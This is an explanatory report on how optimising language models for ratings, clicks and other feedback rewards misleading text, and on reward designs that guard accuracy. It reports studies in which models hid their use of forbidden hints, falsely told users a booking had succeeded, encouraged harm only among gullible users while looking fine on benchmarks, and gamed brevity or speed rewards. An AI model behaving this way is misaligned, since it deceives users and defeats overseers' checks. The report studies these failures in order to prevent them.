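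Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the models were trained, though they had not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. That remedy requires known answers, which are rarely available for an open-ended rationale.

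The time limit probably matters a lot, since few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. With more time, evaluators might have caught more of the false evidence. The models were also small and are now old. But people who rate summaries or long explanations often work quickly too, and the evaluators in this experiment at least had the source in front of them.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the internal activity of a model trained with RLHF, but their detector did little better than guessing. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

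### Explanations that hide the real reason

A sound and convincing rationale can still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, study this by putting a forbidden hint in the prompt. In their Math Book test, Llama-3.1-8B has to solve an algebra problem and is told not to use the worked solutions in the prompt, which include the solution to that problem. In BiasQA, the model has to choose a pronoun for a sentence without relying on stereotypes about the profession it mentions.

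To test whether a hint mattered, the researchers remove it and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the hint probably influenced the original answer. They count an explanation as unfaithful if the original answer was correct (or, in BiasQA, stereotyped), the new answer is not, and the explanation never mentions using the hint.

The reward models tested receive only the prompt and the response. On Math Book, they gave high scores to correct solutions but lower scores to those that acknowledged using the forbidden material. Selecting the best of 16 responses with a 27-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged the hint fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Much of the rise in accuracy came from better selection of correct answers rather than heavier use of the hint, since the advantage over prompts without the solution shrank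 from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The result is clearer on BiasQA, where the corresponding gap in stereotyped answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points while acknowledgements rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a similar preference when they used GPT-4o as a reward model. In 63% to 71% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote the responses, it gave the higher score to the response that hid a hint's influence. Some prompts included an instruction not to be swayed by the hint, which gives a judge a reason to penalise an admission, but the preference was also strong without that instruction. Choosing the shorter response selected the unfaithful one even more often, in 69% to 82% of comparisons. A length penalty, which developers often use to stop models from padding their answers, could therefore make explanations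 less truthful.

Ferreira and colleagues propose giving the reward model the result of the hint-removal test. If removing the hint changes the answer, a program adds a sentence to the response stating that the model used the hint. The reward model can then penalise it. A stricter version adds the sentence only if the original answer was also the one the hint pointed to. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations after DPO on pairs labelled by two reward models.

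| Training | Math Book, 8B reward model | Math Book, 27B reward model | BiasQA, 8B reward model | BiasQA, 27B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| DPO with the ordinary reward model | 25.7 | 27.2 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| DPO with the added admission | 24.5 | 28.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| DPO with the stricter version | 22.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 12.3 |

Ordinary preference training hardly changed the share of unfaithful explanations with the smaller reward model, but with the larger one it raised the share by half on BiasQA. Adding the admission brought the share below its original level. The remedy did little on Math Book, where even the stricter version left more than a fifth of the explanations unfaithful.

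Developers also have to know which hint to look for and how to remove it without changing the rest of the question. This is easy when the hint is a worked solution or the name of a profession. It is much harder with a photograph, because the model may have relied on any detail in the image or on what it has learned about similar scenes.

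## What goes wrong when user satisfaction is the reward

Most of the feedback described so far came from people or AI systems that developers had asked to judge outputs. A company with many users can collect feedback without asking anyone, by treating a click, a purchase or a heart under a reply as a sign of approval. Training on these signals is riskier when the system generates text, because it can write whatever gets clicks, including claims that its source doesn't support, whereas a ranker can only reorder existing pages.

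### Why developers use behavioural signals

Behavioural data are cheap and plentiful. In *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a headline scorer for the Chinese search company Baidu on 8 million pairs from its logs, more than 100 times the number of comparisons in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study.

Users also know what they want from a product, while annotators have to guess. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that ordinary RLHF trains models to follow researchers' guidelines, and that real users often have other goals. A sighted annotator, for instance, may not know which details a blind reader needs.

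There is good evidence that users' behaviour carries information. *Behavior-based evaluation of session satisfaction* (2018) describes a model at Baidu that predicts from behaviour whether a search session satisfied the user. The model was right about 82% of the sessions it flagged (precision) and found 79% of those it should have flagged (recall), while human annotators did worse. *Measuring Service Level Learning Effects in Search via Query Randomized Experiments*, from Amazon, cites a finding that features based on past behaviour improve search by as much as 31%. It also warns that such features create a loop in which some users' clicks change the results others see later.

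### What each signal can mean

| Signal | What developers hope it means | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Click | The item is useful | A high position; a misleading title; curiosity |
| Long reading time | The page was worth reading | Confusing text; a search for something that the headline promised |
| Repeat search | The user likes the service | The first results were poor |
| Thumbs up or heart | The answer was good | A friendly tone; agreement with the user's opinion; a false answer that sounded right |
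| Purchase | The product suits the buyer | A discount; a decision made earlier; a false claim that the buyer has not yet discovered |

Companies combine signals to rule out some of these alternatives. According to a talk about Microsoft's search engine Bing, published by VWO, a click counts as successful if the user does not return to the results within 20 seconds. This excludes clicks from people who see at once that they have opened the wrong page. It still includes clicks from people who read for half a minute before realising that the article contradicts its title, or who never realise it.

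A missing click is just as ambiguous. A user may leave a results page without clicking because the page was useless or because it already contained the answer. Search engineers call the second case good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) reports a live test in which a new ranking model raised click measures but lowered predicted good abandonment, and another test in which a click measure fell while predicted good abandonment rose. Someone who believes a false AI-written answer also leaves without clicking, and the log looks the same as if the answer had been true.

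### Noise, bias and manipulation

Suppose a news app tests two headlines for the story about the council that postponed closing a library. In the long run, 5.0% of users click the true headline, "Council delays library closure", and 5.5% click the false one, "Council votes to close library".

The first few results will contain a lot of *noise*, which is random variation. After 1,000 views of each headline, the standard error of the difference is

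> √(0.050 × 0.950 / 1,000 + 0.055 × 0.945 / 1,000) = 0.010

or one percentage point. The real difference is half that, so the true headline will appear to be ahead about 31% of the time. After 100,000 views of each, the standard error is a tenth as large and the false headline will almost certainly lead. More data therefore cure noise.

Larger samples do not remove *systematic bias*, in which the signal consistently differs in one direction from what the developer wants. The false headline attracts more clicks because a closure is bigger news than a delay, so a larger sample only makes it more likely that the app will choose it. Developers can correct a bias if they can measure its cause, as search engines do with position bias. But the click log doesn't record which headlines are false, so developers can't use it to correct this one.

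With *manipulation*, the output changes the judgment used to evaluate it. A summary might add that "the council confirmed the decision is final", which persuades readers that they don't need to open the article, so they give the summary a thumbs up. A correction estimated before training may fail because the model can learn new ways to influence people. Collecting more ratings from the same readers adds judgments that the text has already influenced.

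### Worse search results, better numbers

The best-known case of a misleading satisfaction signal is a live experiment at Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user rose by over 10%. Greg Linden (2012), quoting the paper on his blog, writes that revenue per user rose by over 30% because people clicked on advertisements instead of the poor results. Bing's two main measures of progress were its share of searches and its revenue, so the bug counted as a success on both.

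Splitting the number of queries into two parts makes the problem clear:

> queries per user = visits per user × queries per visit

Suppose someone visits a search engine ten times a month and needs 1.5 queries per visit, for a total of 15 queries. With worse results, the same person needs 1.8 queries per visit and comes back only 9.5 times. The total rises 14% to 17.1 queries, although both changes reflect lower satisfaction.

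Visits per user are a better measure, but they respond slowly. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* uses them as its standard for long-run engagement. The paper's prediction of user success showed a statistically significant change about 2.5 times as often as visits per user did, which lets a company run shorter tests on fewer users. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to rely on a faster proxy.

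More recent data show a similar pattern with advertising. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which users in the control group made 5.14 searches each. Users who saw the most advertisements made 0.17 more (3.3%), but their daily engagement was about 2% lower. They may have searched more because the advertisements made it harder to find what they wanted, though the counts alone can't establish the reason.

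Such harm can take a long time to appear. Linden recalls that pop-up advertisements at Amazon did well in tests because they raised short-term revenue. Amazon kept them for months before it could show that they were reducing both revenue and customer happiness.

Harry Shum, who ran research and development at Bing, writes in his introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's blog post *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that no perfect measure of satisfaction exists. Once learning systems are powerful enough, he adds, the choice of substitute measure strongly affects which results people see.

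### How training amplifies a small advantage

The optimal-policy formula for preference tuning shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model embellishes 5% of its texts with details that aren't in the source. Readers like the details, so an embellished text gets a reward one unit higher than a plain one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the embellished text would therefore win 73% of comparisons.

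The odds of an embellished text start at 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β), where β is again the weight of the drift penalty. At β = 1 the odds rise to 0.143, so the optimal policy embellishes 12.5% of its texts. At β = 0.2 the multiplier is 148, and the optimal policy embellishes 89%. The table also includes a case in which readers hardly care.

| Comparisons that the embellished text wins | Reward gap | Embellished at β = 1 | Embellished at β = 0.5 | Embellished at β = 0.2 |
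|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 6.0% | 7.3% | 12.5% |
| 73% | 1.0 | 12.5% | 28.0% | 89% |

At β = 0.2, tuning more than doubles how often embellishment occurs, even if readers choose it only 55% of the time.

Best-of-n selection has the same problem. If 5% of candidates are embellished, a set of 16 includes at least one embellished candidate 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). If the scorer always ranked embellished texts first, 56% of readers would see one, compared with 5% without selection. The real figure would be lower, because scores also depend on other qualities of the text.

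### Kuaishou's click-selected notifications

Kuaishou, the video company whose product search appeared earlier, sends its users notifications that invite them to watch a particular video. Its staff can write only a few thousand a day. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PushGen*, describe a deployed system that writes several notifications for each video and sends the one that should attract the most clicks:

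1. A vision-language model describes the video, using its frames, speech transcript, title and category.
2. A language model with 8 billion parameters turns the description into candidate notifications in several styles, such as suspenseful, emotional or practical. It learned from more than 70,000 past notifications with good click rates, few complaints and a high share of viewers who kept watching.
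3. A small scoring model compares the candidates with the notification from the previous system and chooses one.

To train the scorer, Kuaishou sent different notifications for the same video to small groups of users and recorded which had the higher click rate. Comparing texts for the same video removes the effect of a famous creator or a popular subject. The scorer picked the text with the higher click rate in 73.6% of test pairs. It was right 70% of the time when the two click rates were closest and 79% when they were furthest apart. Noise would produce this pattern, because chance is more likely to determine which text gets the higher rate when the two are close.

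In live tests, the system replaced 85.2% of the machine-written notifications, and the click rate for the replaced texts rose by 14.08%. Across all notifications for public videos, including those that people wrote, the click rate rose by 4.03%. The number of daily users rose by 0.067%.

Bie and colleagues also experimented with DPO and reinforcement learning but decided not to use them for now. Users are much more likely to click a notification that mentions a celebrity or a specific number, so a generator trained on clicks could learn to add names and numbers whether or not they appear in the video. The researchers consider such hallucinations unacceptable and plan to add checks on the notifications' content.

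Their caution is well founded, but it also applies to part of the deployed system. In the published formula, the scorer's only input is the two texts, so it can't detect that a named celebrity isn't in the video. If the generator occasionally adds a false name, the scorer will tend to select the candidate containing it. Selecting training examples by click rate could have a similar effect, although the requirement that people kept watching should remove some misleading texts.

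How often this happens is unknown, because the paper gives no hallucination rate for either the old or the new notifications. The small rise in daily users suggests the new texts did not drive people away, but the test lasted only days.

### Baidu's personalised headlines

Baidu trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write headlines for a feed with about 100 million daily users. For each item, the model writes a list of alternative headlines, and a second system picks one for each reader. The training uses a form of reinforcement learning closely related to GRPO. It rewards the model for a high predicted click rate, for variety and for differing from the original headline, and penalises headlines that fail an automatic check for safety and consistency with the content.

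Chen, Cheng and colleagues also trained a version without the check. The table gives results from an offline test, without users. The entailment score is an automatic measure of whether a headline follows from the content it describes.

| Training | Predicted click score | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 9.16 | 75.66 |
| Reinforcement learning with the check | 11.38 | 80.17 |
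| Reinforcement learning without the check | 12.79 | 47.32 |

Without the check, the predicted click score rose by another 12% and the entailment score fell by 33 points. Kuaishou's paper lacks this kind of measurement, and the result supports Kuaishou's decision to hold back reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether real users would have clicked more, because the click score is a prediction and the generator may have learned to exploit its errors.

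The version with the check went live and, compared with the original headlines, raised the click rate by 2.57% and reading time by 0.87%. Chen, Cheng and colleagues take the increase in reading time as proof that the headlines are not clickbait. However, if that figure refers to users' total reading time, the time spent per click fell by at least 1.7%, because clicks rose more than reading time. Some of the extra clicks may have led to articles that readers quickly left. The live test did not measure whether the headlines were accurate.

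### Personalised review summaries

Feedback can also produce text that is misleading even though every statement in it is supported. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) describes a system that summarises product reviews for individual shoppers. It sorts review sentences by topic, estimates how much each shopper cares about each topic, and selects sentences to match. A language model then rewrites the selected sentences as a summary.

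Purchases would be a poor guide to whether a summary helped, as the researchers point out, because people often browse without buying. The system instead uses a rating of each summary between 0 and 1 and updates the weight of every topic:

> new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × (rating − usual rating) × topic's share of the summary)

Here η controls the speed of learning. Suppose a shopper starts with equal weights on fragrance, packaging and skin reactions, and reads a summary that is 80% about fragrance and 10% about each of the others. If η is 1 and the shopper rates the summary 0.4 above their usual rating, the weight on fragrance rises from 33% to 40% and the other two fall to 30%. The next summary will include less about skin reactions. The shopper might have cared a great deal about reports of a rash, but the rating can't reflect their view of sentences that the summary left out. The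 system reduces this risk by keeping every weight above a minimum and, in one version, by adding randomness to its choice of sentences.

No existing dataset contained ratings of this kind, so Roy and colleagues simulated them. When the simulated shoppers used the same topics as the system, learning from ratings raised a measure of how well the chosen sentences matched their interests from 0.10 to 0.40. The average rating rose by only 0.002 to 0.022 when the ratings came from simulations that were more independent of the system.

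A separate study involved 61 real people recruited through personal networks. Given a viewing scenario, they preferred a summary tailored to it over a general one in 181 of 259 comparisons (69.9%). This is reasonable evidence that people like tailored summaries, but it does not test learning from real ratings. Participants judged how relevant and useful the summaries were, and the study did not measure whether the summaries fairly represented the reviews.

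### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained on hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use.

The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

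| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in live use | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, offline | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart as they end a conversation, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The trained model began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in reply to a greeting. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

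Farewells explain little of the increase in hearts, however. If the additional 2.1% of replies containing "bye" earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for only about 7% of the increase. Most of the rest probably came from a warmer tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the replies contained more exclamation marks. Users may have enjoyed these replies more, so part of the 28% increase may reflect real satisfaction. The whole increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies.

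The correlation of 0.95 came from models that had not been trained on hearts, and it did not predict the farewells. The farewells resulted from the same over-optimisation that affected the summarisers. The heart scorer also gave low scores to justified refusals, since few users respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to offset these low scores.

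A chatbot's replies often have no source document, but truth still matters when users ask factual questions. Han and colleagues found that users tend to give hearts to factual answers they *perceive* as correct, which could include confident errors.

### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied texts that do have a source. Their models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two messages without seeing the sources.

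The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to imitate the winning messages and to predict what the audience thought of them. They then used GPT-4o to check for messages that misrepresented their source. The win rates compare each trained model with the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Qwen win rate | Qwen messages with false claims | Llama win rate | Llama messages with false claims |
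|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article had reported at least 78.

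The paper's abstract makes the effect sound larger than it was. The "188.6%" rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of social media posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but these figures come from different training methods, and the one that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. In the sales task, each model's increase in misrepresentation was about four pitches among 1,024 test products, which could be chance.

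The false claims also cannot explain why the trained models won. Llama's pitches gained about six percentage points in win rate, while only 0.3% more of them misrepresented the product, so most of the gain must have come from pitches that GPT-4o rated as accurate. The false claims seem to be a side effect of training for appeal with no reward for accuracy.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the simulated audience predicted human taste to some degree. The participants weren't asked to check the claims.

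### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave the model information about each user, whereas El and Zou's models wrote one message for everyone. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, over several rounds of conversations. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which resembles DPO but learns from ratings of single outputs instead of pairs.

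In one of their four settings, the model tries to book something for the user, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Mentioning the error tended to get a thumbs down. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Someone who reads a summary without opening the document is in a similar position to this user.

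In another setting, users tell the model about a temptation such as drug use. At first, every simulated user gave positive feedback when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour, and the model learned to encourage it. The researchers then limited this feedback to 2% of users, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to encourage harm among those users but gave the other 98% appropriate advice. An appendix reports the same result when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

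Good feedback from most users doesn't prevent this, because the optimal policy depends on the input. Suppose again that a model embellishes 5% of its texts and β is 0.2. If 2% of users reward embellishment by one unit and the rest penalise it by one unit, a model that can tell the two groups apart will embellish 89% of texts for the first group and 0.04% for the second. The overall rate falls from 5% to 1.8%, so anyone who monitored only the average would conclude that the model had become more accurate.

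Standard tests were similarly uninformative in the experiment. Models that had learned harmful behaviour often scored no worse than the original model on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference in scores disappeared.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in data from ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

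The main weakness of the study is that the researchers designed the feedback. Their simulated users rewarded lies and bad advice, so the experiment shows that models can learn such behaviour when it is rewarded, but not how often real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that real feedback could also be flawed because people like to hear that they are right, rate answers before the consequences appear, and cannot see everything the system did. A few may also reward harmful behaviour on purpose. The models were also small by current standards, though the researchers saw similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

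In Wen and colleagues' experiment, human evaluators also accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, which makes the basic mechanism more credible. But targeting requires information about the person giving the feedback. A model usually has none about a paid annotator, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Baidu's headline selector, by comparison, receives each reader's age, education, estimated spending level and last 20 interests. Nobody has shown that it sends less accurate headlines to the readers who are easiest to mislead, but the published results are averages over all readers, so they would not reveal such a pattern.

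## Rewards and checks that protect accuracy

Baidu's headline experiment showed how much an accuracy check can matter when a model is also rewarded for clicks. Developers still have to decide how to combine the check with other rewards. If they simply add the scores, an answer that contains a false claim can still score well because it is rich in detail. Gated rewards are meant to prevent this by giving little or no credit to an answer that fails the check.

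### How SearchLLM's gate works

SearchLLM answers search questions on the Chinese social platform RedNote. As Wu, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), it draws on users' notes, web pages and live data, picks out the relevant evidence and writes an answer from it. During training, AI judges and simple rules give each answer two sets of scores between 0 and 1:

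- Nine scores are for required checks. Four of these concern false or unsupported claims, three concern coherence, and two concern format and length.
- The other scores measure usefulness, such as whether the answer addresses the question, relies on good evidence and puts the main point first.

The reward multiplies the two sets together:

> gate = geometric mean of (s + δ) / (1 + δ) over all required checks
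>
> reward = gate × weighted average of the usefulness scores

Here, s is the score on one check. The geometric mean of m numbers is the m-th root of their product, so a single number near zero lowers it much more than it would lower an ordinary average. The constant δ (0.01 in SearchLLM) keeps the gate above zero. Without it, the calculation would involve the logarithm of zero, and tiny differences between nearly failed checks would have very large effects.

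Suppose someone asks whether the council is closing the library. One answer is thorough and well organised but wrongly says yes, and it scores 0.95 for usefulness. A plainer answer correctly says that the council postponed the closure, and it scores 0.5. The correct answer passes every check, so its gate is 1 and its reward is 0.5. For the false answer, each failed check contributes 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, and the reward depends on how many checks there are.

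| Required checks | Checks failed | Gate | Reward of the false answer | Answer with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.20 | True |
| 7 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.49 | True |
| 8 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.53 | False |
| 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 | False |
| 9 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.34 | True |

The gate weakens as developers add checks, because the m-th root reduces the effect of each failure. With SearchLLM's nine checks, an answer that fails only one can still win. One check covers obvious falsehoods in the first sentence, and another covers every claim. An answer that opens with the false statement about the library should fail both checks and lose, but an answer that puts it in the last paragraph might fail only the claim-level check and win.

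Either of two simple changes would fix this. Giving the four accuracy checks a separate gate would reduce the false answer's reward to 0.30 after one failed check. Keeping all nine checks together but lowering δ to 0.0001 would reduce it to 0.34.

A second weakness comes from GRPO, which only compares answers within a group. If all 16 answers to a question fail the same check completely, the gate lowers their rewards by the same proportion, which does not change how they compare. Training then favours the false answer that looks most useful.

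### What the gate achieved

Wu, Zhou and colleagues started from a 30-billion-parameter model that had already learned the task from examples. They trained one version with the gate and another with a plain weighted sum of the same scores.

| Score | Before | Weighted sum | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from hallucination (required) | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Basic quality (required) | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
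| Format (required) | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Richness | 0.922 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The paper argues that a weighted sum improves usefulness but worsens performance on the required checks. That may have happened at times during training, but the finished weighted-sum model improved on every score in the table. The gate did even better on hallucination, cutting the gap to a perfect score from 0.029 to 0.016. Its largest advantage was in the use of evidence, which is not a required check.

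All these scores come from the reward system itself, so a model that had learned to exploit the judges' mistakes would also score well. To limit such mistakes, Wu, Zhou and colleagues calibrated the judges with two groups of annotators. One group saw only the question and the answer, as a user would. The other also saw the judge's reasoning and the evidence it cited, which helped them find plausible falsehoods. Senior experts settled disagreements. On a test set, the judge for individual claims agreed with experts 91.9% of the time, compared with 52.9% for a more conventional reward model. Scoring occupied 16 of the 18 machines in the experiment.

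Experts also compared answers to 1,000 queries without knowing which model wrote each answer, and preferred the gated model's answers more often than the other systems'. This is better evidence than the automatic scores, although the experts judged richness, brevity and logic as well as accuracy.

RedNote then tested the gated model on live users, giving each version 10% of the traffic. "Valid consumption", the share of sessions in which the user stays on the answer for more than five seconds, rose by 1.03%, and repeat searches fell by 2.81%. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning, so the test doesn't show what the gate added to a plain sum.

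Neither measure would reveal a convincing falsehood. In one example from the paper, a user asks why a succulent has bumps on its leaves. The older model names the right disease but calls it bacterial and recommends antibiotics, which do nothing against a fungus. SearchLLM identifies it as fungal and recommends a fungicide. The owner would probably have read either answer for more than five seconds, and might not have searched again until the plant got worse. RedNote's staff therefore also audit a sample of answers every day, and the paper reports that severe errors stayed minimal.

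### Why adding rewards can go wrong

Stronger evidence for gating comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers add an easy reward, such as one for short responses, to a hard one for correct answers.

Suppose a serious attempt at a problem is correct 90% of the time but never short, while a bare guess is always short and never correct. If each reward is worth one point, a guess earns 1 and a serious attempt earns 0.9 on average. Training therefore favours guessing, even if the model starts out attempting most problems. More generally, the shortcut's advantage is

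> (1 − η) × (1 − ρ)

where η is the chance that a response earns both rewards together, and ρ is the chance that a serious attempt succeeds when it doesn't. The advantage disappears only if one of these chances is 1.

When Li, Woo and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on the sum of its rewards for correctness and brevity, it solved 22.0% of problems in at least one of four attempts. When they rewarded brevity only for correct answers, it solved 58.1%, and its responses were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. Without that condition, one model answered a question about a remainder with only a boxed "1", which was wrong. Other models wrote programs that exited immediately, which earned a reward for speed.

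Lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. The example above suggests why. If brevity is worth 0.5 points, guessing is a bad strategy on problems the model solves 90% of the time but a good one on problems it solves 30% of the time.

Accuracy checks for summaries and search answers are less reliable than correctness checks in mathematics, and if the gate misses a false claim, the answer still receives the full reward for usefulness. A summary or search answer can also easily be accurate by saying almost nothing, whereas a mathematical answer has to solve the problem. SearchLLM's reward multiplies the gate by usefulness, so an answer that passes every check but tells the reader little still scores low.

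### All-or-nothing rewards

Developers can avoid the weakness of SearchLLM's averaged gate by giving no reward to any answer with a serious failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Adding more criteria makes this gate stricter.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) drops the usefulness scores. The system retrieves documents related to an answer and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction with them, and 0 otherwise. The penalty for drifting from the reference model is supposed to preserve the model's other skills. Under the optimal-policy formula, all answers with a reward of 1 keep their original proportions relative to one another. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers to some question contradict the documents, 5% are correct and 5% are "I do not know". With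 β = 0.2, the optimal policy gives a contradictory answer 6% of the time and each of the other two 47%.

This reward catches contradictions but can miss unsupported additions. If an answer says the council postponed the closure "after weeks of protests" and no retrieved document mentions protests, the answer still gets the full reward. Developers who want strict faithfulness have to require support for each claim, but this will also reject some true claims because the search missed the evidence for them.

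A hard gate also fails when almost nothing passes it. If only 1% of a model's answers are acceptable, a group of 16 contains no acceptable answer 85% of the time. All the rewards are then zero, and the group provides no training signal. To avoid this, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks. Partial credit can again let a false answer win, so worked examples or easier tasks are safer when accuracy is the priority.

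### Asking users whether they are satisfied

Besides using a gate to limit what a model can do to gain approval, developers can look for a better measure of approval than clicks. The most direct way is to ask users. Kuaishou puts a one-question survey, "Are you satisfied with this video?", at the bottom of some videos. It appears only after viewers have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, and they can choose "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains its ranker on the answers.

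The main difficulty is that survey answers are scarce. The survey appears on about 0.5% of video views and fewer than 2% of those produce an answer, or less than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, clicks and watch time would outweigh so few answers. Li, He and colleagues therefore train a separate small network on the answers, without altering the main ranker. A DPO loss then transfers what the small network has learned to the ranker.

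This loss replaces DPO's usual frozen reference model with the survey network, which keeps learning from new answers. The ranker has to separate a satisfying video from an unsatisfying one more clearly than the survey network does. When viewers' answers strongly favour one video, the ranker therefore needs a wider gap between the two to reach the same loss.

In a seven-day live test on two parts of the app, satisfied survey responses rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a per cent on both. The survey has an advantage over clicks because a viewer who regrets opening a misleading video can say so. But people answer while the video is playing, usually before they could learn that a claim in it was false. People who leave a long video within the first few seconds never see the question. The survey also has no question about accuracy,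 and most viewers wouldn't know whether the video was accurate.

### Rewarding what happens after the click

Another Kuaishou system chooses which videos to promote in notifications. PushGen selects a notification's wording by its expected clicks, but Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *HGenPush* that training only on clicks leads to clickbait recommendations. Their reward therefore also counts what users do with each video they watch after opening a notification.

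| Behaviour | Points |
|---|---|
| Watching for long enough to count as a valid play, visiting the creator's profile, or spending time in the comments | +2 each |
| Liking, following, sharing or commenting | +1 each |
| Leaving quickly | −2 |
| Marking a dislike | −5 |
| Reporting the video | −10 |

The system adds up the points for each video and compares the total with the totals for the other videos in the same session, much as GRPO compares answers to one question. In a live test, adding this reward raised complete plays by 0.90%, likes by 0.75% and shares by 7.57%. The reward hardly affected the system's ability to predict clicks. In an offline test, the right video was among the top 100 candidates 39.4% of the time with the reward and 39.6% without it. A simpler method, which gave videos with longer watch times more weight in training, reduced that figure to 33.9%.

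These rules should work well against a title that doesn't match its video, because people leave quickly, but they may work badly against a false claim that holds attention. Suppose a video wrongly announces that the library is closing. Someone watches it (+2), opens the comments to see whether it's true (+2) and posts a correction (+1), for a total of 5. An accurate video that the same person watches and likes earns 3. Only a dislike or a report would put the accurate video ahead, and both require the viewer to know or suspect that something is wrong.

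### Citations that please without supporting

Search answers seem to avoid this problem because they can cite sources for users to check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether users' preferences depend on citation quality. They collected more than 12,000 votes from people who compared two anonymous answers to their own questions. For about 800 conversations, they then used an AI pipeline to open the cited pages and classify each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant.

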